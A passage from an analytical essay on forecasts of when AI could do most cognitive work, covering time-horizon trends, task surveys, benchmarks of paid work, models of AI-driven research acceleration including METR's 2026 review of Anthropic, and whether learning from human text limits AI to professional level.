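| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 80% | April 2029 | October 2031 |

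If the 50% horizon doubled every 89 days, it would reach a work-month in January 2027 and a work-year in November 2027. The starting point is also uncertain. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, every date in the four-month column moves five months later, and if it was 66 hours, ten months earlier.

An 80% success rate is still too low for a lot of work. Kwa and colleagues had too little data to measure horizons at 95% or above, but the logistic curve gives a rough estimate. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of three and a half minutes. Raising the 99% horizon to 12 hours would take two and a half years if horizons double every four months, and four and a half years if they double every seven.

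It is harder to decide what length of task represents "most cognitive labour". *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed text-based tasks for the research group MIT FutureTech, found that the median task took a person 2.75 hours and nine tenths took 25 hours or less. On these trends, the 80% horizon reaches 25 hours between March 2027 and January 2028. AI would then be expected to do most cognitive labour around that time if jobs are collections of separate tasks. But if a job is more like one long project, in which this month's decisions depend on last year's, the relevant length is a work-year, which gives a date between 2029 and 2031.

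### Gradual gains across many occupations

Mertens and colleagues started with O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. They kept the 63% of tasks that GPT-4 classified as ones where a language model could save at least a tenth of the time. They used GPT-5 to write short examples of each task that included all the necessary information. Then 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, produced answers of up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A 7 means a manager would accept the answer as minimally sufficient without edits, and a 9 means its quality is superior.

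The March 2026 version of the study covered just over 3,000 tasks, and the current version covers 6,648, with about 61,000 ratings. Averaged over all the models, including small and old ones, 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient. Far fewer were superior, roughly a quarter for a task of about three hours, based on the study's fitted curve. Legal work had one of the lowest rates of sufficient answers, at 50%, and text-based tasks in installation and repair had one of the highest, at 69%.

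The study's title refers to two ways automation might arrive. If success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer, a better model suddenly succeeds at tasks that the previous one nearly always failed, like a wave breaking over them. With a gentler decline, a better model improves a little on everything, like a rising tide. The researchers' estimates imply that making a task ten times longer cuts a 50% success rate to about 25% on METR's data, but only to about 43% in their own survey. They conclude that AI is advancing like a tide, which gives workers more warning.

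Mertens and colleagues suspect their curve is flatter because METR's tasks have more definite answers and come from a narrower field. But their curve is almost as flat for computing occupations as it is overall, so the narrower field can't be the main reason. The survey's format may matter more. Someone who reads 700 words about a week-long project is judging a summary, and may miss mistakes that would show up when somebody tried to use the work. But the researchers thought the word limit would, if anything, make long tasks look harder for AI.

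Because the curve is so flat, a small improvement in success rates at every task length makes the 50% horizon much longer. Horizons in the survey doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's did, but the best models' 80% horizon never exceeded about five minutes up to the third quarter of 2025. The researchers therefore prefer to track success rates at a fixed task length, where the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

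The March version projected that by 2029 AI would succeed at most of the tasks 80% to 95% of the time, at minimally sufficient quality. The current version projects 88% to 97% by 2030 at the same quality, and 78% to 91% at superior quality. Near-perfect success at the quality of an average worker would take until about 2035. The researchers treat all these projections as upper bounds, because they assume that AI keeps improving at its recent pace even though growth in computing power may slow. But the survey includes no models from 2026, so it can't show whether the latest gains in software have reached other occupations.

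### Why tests of paid work disagree

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, tests AI models on producing documents, spreadsheets and other products of professional work, and expert graders compare the results with a professional's. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that it has 1,320 tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts.

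AI does far worse on other tests. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues gave AI agents 240 complete freelance projects, such as designing a product or animating a video. A project counts as done only if a reasonable client would accept the whole result, and in October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of them. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) still gave a failure rate above 95% for remote freelance projects. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) introduces more than 1,000 tasks, developed with over 250 industry experts, that cover 55 fields of non-physical work and have checkable results. In June 2026, agents on average fully passed fewer than 1% of the tasks in its hardest tier.

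These results are compatible because the tests have different standards. Parity on GDPval means graders like the AI's work about as much as the professional's, but some of the AI's work may still contain serious mistakes. The Remote Labor Index gives no credit for a project that is 90% finished. The client rejects an otherwise good video if its soundtrack stops halfway through. The score on Agents' Last Exam is low partly because it covers only the hardest tier and averages over many combinations of model and software, so the best agents score higher.

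Each test also samples a different part of cognitive labour. *JobBench* (2026) samples the work that experts most want to hand over to AI. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 benchmarks with all 1,016 occupations in the US labour market and found that the benchmarks focus heavily on programming, while most employment and pay are in other kinds of work. If most office work resembles a GDPval task, AI is already close to being able to do it, but if most of it resembles a whole freelance project, AI was still far from able to do it in spring 2026.

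### From tasks to whole jobs

METR's tasks are cleaner than most work because they have clear instructions and a result that software can check. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

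If that pattern holds more widely, messiness would delay automation but not stop it. Epoch AI cites a METR finding that horizons for using a computer by sight, clicking through windows as a person does, are 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline figures. METR also found that these horizons have doubled about twice a year, which puts them roughly three years behind.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap is widening. In November 2026 he compared METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the time horizon on OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. This is some of the best evidence against forecasts that put the date very soon, because it comes from real research work. But it covers only a few months, and employees may give AI harder work as models improve, which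 would hide some of the progress.

METR's November update found similar weaknesses. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to use on tasks like these because nobody has a quick way to check the answers.

Experienced employees also know things that METR's timed professionals did not. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems than the people who maintained it. AI's success rate matched the rate predicted from the contractors' times. At that ratio, a job that takes a newcomer 12 hours might take the person who normally does it between 40 minutes and two and a half hours. A company that replaced an experienced employee with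 AI would lose much of this advantage, unless the AI could learn on the job.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that software engineers may oversee projects lasting months or years, while METR's suite covers jobs of a day or two. He also considers 50% success a low bar for a technology whose main problem is reliability. Retrying helps in programming, where tests can detect a failed attempt, but not with a tax return that a company has already filed.

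Epoch AI objects to using benchmarks to forecast the automation of jobs at all. A benchmark has to be quick to run and score, which favours neat, self-contained tasks, and AI reached parity on GDPval without much visible effect on the economy. As an alternative, one of its researchers gave AI three tasks from his own job in early 2026:

- Claude rebuilt the web page for an economic model, but many of its numbers were wrong. He gave AI an even chance of succeeding by late 2027.
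- Claude wrote an article with so many small errors that he would rather have started again. His date for this was late 2028 or early 2029.
- ChatGPT copied a finished article to a newsletter site but made up the footnotes. He expected AI to manage this task, two hours of drudgery for a person, by mid-2028.

Newer models may already do better. But he doesn't expect to lose his job in 2029 even if all three forecasts come true, because he would spend more time on whatever AI still couldn't do. If AI wrote better questions for the organisation's podcast, for example, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. A forecast that treats a job as a fixed list of tasks will therefore tend to be too early.

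AI may also be slow to take over work that it can do, partly because of cost. METR measures this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and AI achieve the same improvement. AI is cheaper only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which six AI models had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300 on a contest to train a small language model faster. People had put an estimated $250,000 of work into the same contest. The trial didn't include the newest models.

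Companies also have to give the system the information it needs. Mertens and colleagues put all of it in the prompt, but in a real office it may be spread across several databases and one colleague's memory, and regulations may restrict who can use it. In Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens warns against treating the study's success rates as the share of tasks that companies can or should automate today.

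### Whether human tasks have a maximum complexity

People can keep moving to work that AI can't do only if there is always more of it. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model this condition by dividing work into tasks of differing complexity. As technology improves, machines can do every task up to a rising level of complexity. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines can eventually do all of them, and wages collapse. If there is no maximum and enough tasks are extremely complex, people always have work and wages may rise forever. Wages can also fall before full automation if companies automate faster than they invest in new capital.

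Suppose each tenfold improvement in AI automates half of the remaining tasks. AI can then do 87.5% of tasks after three improvements and 99.9% after ten, but never all of them. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, and AI reaches it with the tenth improvement, AI can then do every task. Either way, AI can do most tasks after the first few improvements. Whether there is a maximum therefore matters much more for forecasts of FAOL, which requires automating every occupation, than for forecasts of when AI could do most cognitive labour.

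One argument for a maximum is that a human brain has finite computing power and a person has a finite career. A working life is about 80,000 hours. The 50% horizon would reach that length in 2030 if it doubled every four months, and in 2033 if it doubled every seven. But a long task isn't necessarily a complex one, and large organisations take on projects that no individual could finish. People also keep inventing new kinds of work, though AI might learn those just as quickly.

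### Acemoglu's 5%

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, expects AI to take over or heavily assist with only about 5% of jobs within ten years. The figure comes from his 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, where it refers to tasks, not jobs. He started from an estimate that AI could substantially speed up about 20% of the work done in the US. He then assumed that companies could profitably automate 23% of that work within a decade, which gives 4.6% of the total.

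Business Today reports that in October 2026 he called his figure "no more than a guesstimate". He still expected AI to add only about 1.5% to GDP over ten years. In his view, AI can automate simple office tasks, but many jobs need judgement and social skills, and most firms that use AI aren't yet seeing real gains.

Both numbers Acemoglu multiplied are open to dispute. The 20% comes from research that counts a task only if AI could at least halve the time it takes. Mertens and colleagues counted tasks where AI could save at least a tenth of the time, and 63% qualified. Using their figure would triple Acemoglu's result to about 14%, although the average saving on each task would be smaller. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, where a company often has to pay for a system built for its own purposes. Putting an existing language model to a new use costs much less.

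The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied to Acemoglu in 2024 by putting other published estimates into his framework. Their median estimate was that AI would add about 0.7 percentage points to annual productivity growth, roughly ten times his figure. Other critics object that he leaves out new products and faster scientific progress, which he expects to matter little within a decade.

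Even if Acemoglu is right, AI could become able to do most cognitive work by the early 2030s, because his estimate depends on what companies find profitable.

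## Forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development

Forecasts that extend a trend assume that progress will keep its recent pace. But AI companies now use their own systems for research, so progress could speed up as those systems improve. When AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, it is usually called recursive self-improvement. Some of the earliest forecast dates for the automation of cognitive work depend on it.

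People use the term for very different degrees of automation. In a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, Naam listed five, from AI that makes human researchers more productive to a runaway loop that ends in superintelligence. He also recommended a longer guide to the term by Tom Cunningham. AI companies have clearly reached the mild end of Naam's list, but people disagree about how much further they will get and how soon.

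### How the loop works

AI systems at a company help with research by writing code, running experiments and suggesting ideas. Some of this research makes the company's software more efficient, so it needs less computing power for the same result. The company can then use the same chips to run more copies of its AI, or a more capable version, to do more research.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on how fast good ideas run out. A simple model makes this precise:

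S ∝ E^r

Here S is software efficiency and E is the total research effort so far. The exponent r is the number of times S doubles each time E doubles. If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, research per month is proportional to S.

If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.78 times as much effort as the one before (2 to the power 1/1.2). But the AI workforce has also doubled, so the work takes 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much effort and 1.35 times as long. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.

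If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold gain) take about three years when r is 1.2, five years when it is 1, and nearly 27 years when it is 0.7. Ideas get harder to find in all three cases, but progress speeds up only when the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding them.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates r by comparing the past rate of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with the growth in the number of human researchers. The estimate depends heavily on how researchers measure effort. If efficiency triples every year, r is 1.2 if cumulative effort grows 2.5-fold a year, but 0.7 if it grows 4.8-fold. Counting people also leaves out the growing computing power they use for experiments. If some of the past gains came from this added computing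 power, the estimate of r is too high for a period in which only AI labour grows.

When r is above 1, the formula reaches infinite efficiency after a finite time (about four and a half years in the example), which is impossible in reality. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth of this kind is harder to achieve than recent models borrowed from economics suggest. Growth reaches infinity only if the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop, shrinks rapidly towards zero. Otherwise it may still be faster than exponential. A better training method doesn't help with research until somebody has trained a model with it, which can take weeks or months.

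### Scarce computing power for experiments

A company with twice as many researchers and the same number of chips can't run twice as many large experiments. Economists often represent this limit by multiplying labour by computing power, each raised to an exponent that reflects its importance.

If labour and computing power matter equally, doubling the AI workforce raises research effort by only 41% (the square root of 2 is 1.41). Under this assumption, with r at 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.26 times as long as the last, so the loop slows down. It would speed up only if r were above 2. The loop is weaker still if experiments matter more than this, or if no amount of thinking can replace them.

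Efficiency gains also reduce the compute that some experiments need, which offsets part of the problem. AI with better research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, would run fewer wasteful ones. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and the only sure way to find out is a test that uses a lot of compute.

### What AI companies measure

The easiest way to estimate how much AI speeds up research is to ask the researchers. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as fast at coding, on average. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and thought its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR's reasons were the sample size, the wording and framing of the questions, and the fact that people have difficulty judging their own speed-up.

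Timed trials have given much smaller numbers. METR's study of software developers in early 2025 found that AI made their tasks take 19% longer. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported some evidence of a speed-up in a later trial. Lifland and colleagues put that speed-up at between 4% and 20%. METR thinks the true figure is probably higher, because developers who expected AI to be useful were less likely to join an experiment that might forbid it, and because METR could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

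Another approach is to measure output. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Kwa gives the result as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

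Companies also record how much of the work AI does alone. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by August 2026 Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. Naam points out that, in the same data, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of tasks but completed none fully autonomously.

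According to OpenAI's figures for the first seven months of 2026, its models succeeded without human help 86% of the time on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. In November, Naam estimated the 80% time horizon on internal work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

AI could speed up research a lot even with such short horizons. A researcher who has to correct an AI agent every 15 minutes may still get far more done than one who writes all the code by hand. But correcting the agent takes time, so as long as people have to do it, the number of researchers limits how much AI labour a company can use. To automate research fully, AI would have to work alone for much longer.

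### From AI 2027 to August 2026

In the *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, AI overtakes people after it automates AI research. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that AI progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, up from an estimate of two thirds in February. Their forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier since the previous update, after larger shifts in 2025 and early 2026.

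The August forecasts are for an "automated coder", AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. This is an easier milestone than SAR, which covers all of AI research. The dates assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
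| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three use the same model but give its inputs different values and weigh its methods differently, so their 90% dates are up to 40 years apart.

The original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. Lifland and colleagues became dissatisfied with this method because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two alternatives, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up coding, and they prefer the second.

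A simplified version of the coding method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already doubled programmers' speed, that an automated coder would multiply it by 20, and that the added speed (the multiple minus one) doubled every five months. The added speed must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. Starting from the fourfold speed-up in Anthropic's survey moves the date to September 2027, and starting from a 1.2-fold speed-up, the top of the range from METR's trial, moves it to spring 2029. Measuring today's speed-up better would therefore narrow the forecast considerably.

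The August version of the model also accounts for the training needed before a software improvement can be used, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. This is close to Ord's point about generation time.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had invited them. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR doesn't accept payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

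According to the report, which thezvi quotes at length, Anthropic gave METR access that no outside group had received before. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff surveys, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about AI's contributions to research. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive.

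METR's main published evidence is a series of scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data include three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October. Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, lacked the newest of these data and was 1.7.

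METR's overall estimate of a doubling also draws on unpublished evidence. It compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and applies only to well-specified tasks. Its range is wide, from 1.3 to 3, and the people who worked on the project still disagreed with each other.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to determine. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. Rodriguez adds that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, though other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One published clue is that progress sped up around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. Another is the interviews, in which one researcher described finding promising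 directions because people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked.

In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they gave for an earlier model a few months before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers these answers very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and one person's gain in speed is not the same as the company's. Even if the answers were accurate, a twelvefold gain in labour alongside a twofold gain in progress would be expected if experiments, or work that AI can't yet do, were slowing researchers down.

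METR did not see evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. Its view changed several times as it received more information, so it has little confidence in this conclusion.

### How well the doubling stands up

Anthropic redacted METR's report, which ran to about 100 pages in full, so outsiders can't check most of its reasoning. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

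The published test scores allow a smaller estimate. Rodriguez reports Ord's objection that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord estimates that progress is about 1.4 times as fast as before, which is within METR's range. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores are the part of the evidence that Anthropic allowed METR to publish, and were not the main reason for METR's conclusion.

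Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow. Its acceleration looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones, so part of it may be Anthropic catching up. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced by it.

A more serious limitation is that AECI measures tasks that are easy to check. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, lists this among METR's reasons why it might have overestimated the acceleration. But METR also thinks the index has sometimes understated how much AI's practical effects have grown. For example, mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, even as AI has begun to tackle problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. For the automation of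 office work, the focus on easily checked tasks seems the more important concern, because when progress on programming tests doubles in pace, progress on tasks such as advising a client may speed up much less.

Anthropic's position has changed since the summer. In a public risk report in August, it put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, which METR thinks "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 when it analysed the company's private figures. The factor of two matters because Anthropic promises in its safety policy to strengthen protections once AI has sped up research enough to fit two years of progress into one.

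McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks." According to Rodriguez, Anthropic then stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. The statement supports METR's estimate, but less than independent evidence would, because investors like to hear about fast progress. Anthropic also had a reason not to make the statement, since it commits the company to costly precautions.

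### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's report was the biggest single influence on the forecasts that Lifland and colleagues published on 10 November. They estimate that progress at Anthropic is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, the speedup from AI is 2 to the power 0.8, or 1.74. Using METR's lower and upper figures gives about 1.2 and 2.4.

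They stress that this is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If labour and computing power matter equally, as in the earlier example, and computing power is growing no faster than before, speeding up progress by that amount would take nearly three times as much labour. In *AI 2027*, AI doesn't speed up research this much until five months later.

Their date of 2027 for SAR, which assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, is much earlier than their August forecasts. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, gave SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, which they describe as able to automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. These are among the earliest forecasts for cognitive labour as a whole. The forecasters used several methods to estimate when SAR would arrive.

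| Method | Date for SAR | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 | No further acceleration from automation |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 | Staff estimates are about right |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 | No further acceleration from automation |
| Extend the speed-up from each additional ECI point | July or December 2027 | The later date uses staff estimates, and the earlier one assumes little automation a year ago |
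| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | During 2027 | Software gains alone can sustain the loop |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR | February 2027 | METR's estimate is right |

Most of these dates fall within about a year of each other, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because nearly all the methods use data from Anthropic, and several depend on the same METR estimate or the same staff surveys. If AI progress at Anthropic has sped up by a factor of 1.3 rather than 2, most of the dates would move later.

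The earliest date, February 2027, needs particular caution. The AI Futures Model simulates many futures under different assumptions, and in August even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. The forecasters then kept only the simulations in which it happened. That is reasonable if METR's measurement is right, but such a large disagreement suggests that the measurement may be too high or that the model may be wrong in a way that also affects its later predictions. The forecasters looked for the cause and reached no firm conclusion. They also found that the dates move later if the simulations must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because this rules out many of the futures in which progress is accelerating fastest.

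The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong, and that he considers superintelligence within one to two years much more likely than before. Shlegeris puts the chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three.

### Arguments against a runaway loop

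Naam expects AI to improve very quickly and to become better than people at work that is easy to check. But he calculated in September that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In a simple picture, each gain in AI's ability leads to another. If the loop has only a tenth to a fifth of the strength it needs, a 10% gain would lead to another 1% to 2%, then to much less, and the gains would die out at a total of between 11% and 12.5%.

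The economist Noah Smith sets out both sides of the debate in Noahpinion's November article *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* He lists four of Naam's premises, and METR's findings are relevant to each in a different way.

- There is no sign yet that AI progress has accelerated. METR's report is direct evidence against this, at least for Anthropic. Naam replies that much of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals.
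- AI can automate only short pieces of research. METR's report doesn't contradict this, since AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. But if progress has doubled anyway, short pieces of autonomous work can add up to a large effect.
- AI research has diminishing returns. METR saw no strongly diminishing returns, but it was unsure about bottlenecks, and the public can't see the evidence.
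- Faster progress will need exponentially more computing power and money. METR expected no serious shortage of computing power for 12 months, which leaves open what happens afterwards.

None of this directly tests Naam's estimate of the loop's strength. METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research in October 2026, whereas Naam estimated how much each further improvement in AI would add. Comparable measurements every few months at several companies could settle the question much better than one report. Naam has asked for this kind of openness, and he praises OpenAI for publishing its data while criticising Anthropic's redactions.

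According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has become more expensive. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In the simple model, ideas get harder to find at every value of r, so this conclusion makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out. Naam takes their work to mean that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the recent acceleration. METR excluded only faster growth in training compute as an explanation, and companies can also spend money on staff, experiments and practice tasks for their models.

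The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is much more optimistic about the loop. He compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from failing at simple addition to solving very hard problems in about three years because they could practise on questions with checkable answers. He also estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. A system that worked ten times as fast, for all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, would do 42 times as much, so his figure is about right for time spent working. But testing a new training method can take weeks and a great deal of computing power, whereas a computer can check a formal proof quickly, so Patel's comparison applies best to research that needs only small experiments.

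### Whether the date depends on an explosion

Smith doesn't take a side on whether there will be an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself ever faster. He doubts that the question matters as much as people in San Francisco think. He argues that if an explosion is possible, it will happen, because no country or company can risk stopping. Halving the pace of AI progress, he says, would only postpone it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He also doubts that safety research could keep up with AI that was improving so fast.

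He expects steady progress to make AI superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years, so people would find it hard to tell an explosion from what was already happening. He also doubts that a sudden jump in ability would cause a sudden jump in the economy. Businesses adopted electricity, for example, when it became worthwhile for them, and each local burst of productivity growth ended fairly soon.

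If Smith is right about steady progress, the feedback loop changes the date at which AI could do most cognitive work by several years rather than several decades. The expert panel's median of 2050 for AGI implies much slower progress, so whether the loop works matters a great deal to anyone who agrees with the panel. Smith relies on the public ECI when he writes that everyone agrees AI is improving at a steady rate. METR's evidence of acceleration comes partly from models that Anthropic had not released, so a change of pace inside a company could take months to appear in the ECI.

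## Whether learning from people holds AI near professional level

Language models learn from people, which is a reason to expect their abilities to level off near the human professional level. Most forecasts assume that AI will keep improving past that point.

A model picks up the skill shown in the human writing it learns to predict, and its later training depends partly on scores from human graders. An answer better than anything in that writing would appear only by luck, and if graders couldn't tell it was better, they wouldn't score it higher, so training wouldn't make such answers more common. An AI accountant would end up about as good as the best accountants who wrote its textbooks and graded its tax returns.

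A milder version of the argument predicts that progress will slow down without hitting a ceiling. Catching up with professionals was fairly easy because they had already written down much of what they know. Going past them may take new experiments, long searches for answers or the time of a few rare experts, so each further step would require more resources.

The strong version is true only if copying people can't produce anything better than what they produce, and later training can add only what graders can recognise.

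### What predicting text demands

Predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a textbook gives the number 8,633, followed by its prime factors, 89 and 97. The author probably chose the factors and multiplied them, but a model predicting the text has to factor the product, which is harder. Similarly, a chemist reporting an experiment can copy the result from an instrument, while a model has to predict it from the description of the method.

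The text also comes from millions of authors. A model that predicted the writing of tax lawyers, nurses and chess players equally well would need to know more than any one of them does. So the prediction task itself doesn't limit a model to the human level, and a perfect predictor would be far better than people at many kinds of work.

Real models are not perfect predictors, though. Most text is predictable from style and common knowledge, so a model can get a low average error without learning to factor large numbers. A model that predicts mediocre accountants well will also reproduce their mistakes whenever a question looks like one they would answer.

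### Averaging out the teachers' mistakes

A model can beat each of its teachers without knowing anything that they don't, as long as they make different mistakes. Suppose five accountants independently answer a yes-or-no question about whether an expense is deductible, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

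So the majority is right 84% of the time, more often than any of the five.

If the accountants all learned from the same faulty textbook and always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as each accountant alone. Real professionals probably fall somewhere between making identical mistakes and making independent ones. Suppose everyone gets the same fifth of the questions wrong, and mistakes on the other questions are independent. If each accountant is still right 70% of the time overall, the majority is right 79% of the time, and adding more accountants could never raise that above 80%. On questions that most experts get wrong, voting lowers accuracy. If each of the five is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

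A language model can produce the result of such a vote without anyone holding one. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or chess move, and a setting called the temperature controls how it chooses among them. At a temperature of 1, it chooses in proportion to the probabilities, so it makes each mistake about as often as the people it learned from. At a temperature near 0, it almost always chooses the most probable option. If 40% of players find the best move and the other 60% are spread evenly over ten different blunders, a model that has learned to imitate them will find the best move nearly every time at a low temperature.

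Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this on chess. They trained small language models on games from the website Lichess, written as lists of moves. The models never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, one from those up to 1300 and one from those up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

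At a temperature near 0, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above every player they had learned from. They lost this advantage at higher temperatures. The researchers also prove that if all the teachers cover the same situations equally, a model that copies them exactly at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best of them, because its average score is the average of theirs.

Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits how weak players often lose, by playing reasonably and then making one serious blunder.

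The third model failed to outperform the players whose games it learned from. The researchers think those games were too alike, and they found that moves in common positions varied less in its training data than in the other two sets. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that random slips don't fully explain the difference between 1500 and 2000. Players rated 1500 also share gaps in their understanding, which a vote among them can't correct.

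Combining teachers also helps when they know different things. The same paper proves that if each expert is reliable in one field and guesses in the others, a low-temperature model can outperform every one of them across all the fields combined. A small company that needs advice on tax, contracts and employment law would gain a lot from such a system. But on any one question the system only matches the relevant specialist, and the researchers stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Their chess players were also far below the top level, since 1500 is the rating Lichess gives newcomers.

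Imitation alone can therefore take AI past the typical professional, and perhaps a little past the best one in fields where experts' mistakes are mostly careless. It helps much less where a whole profession makes the same mistake.

### Training with an automatic check

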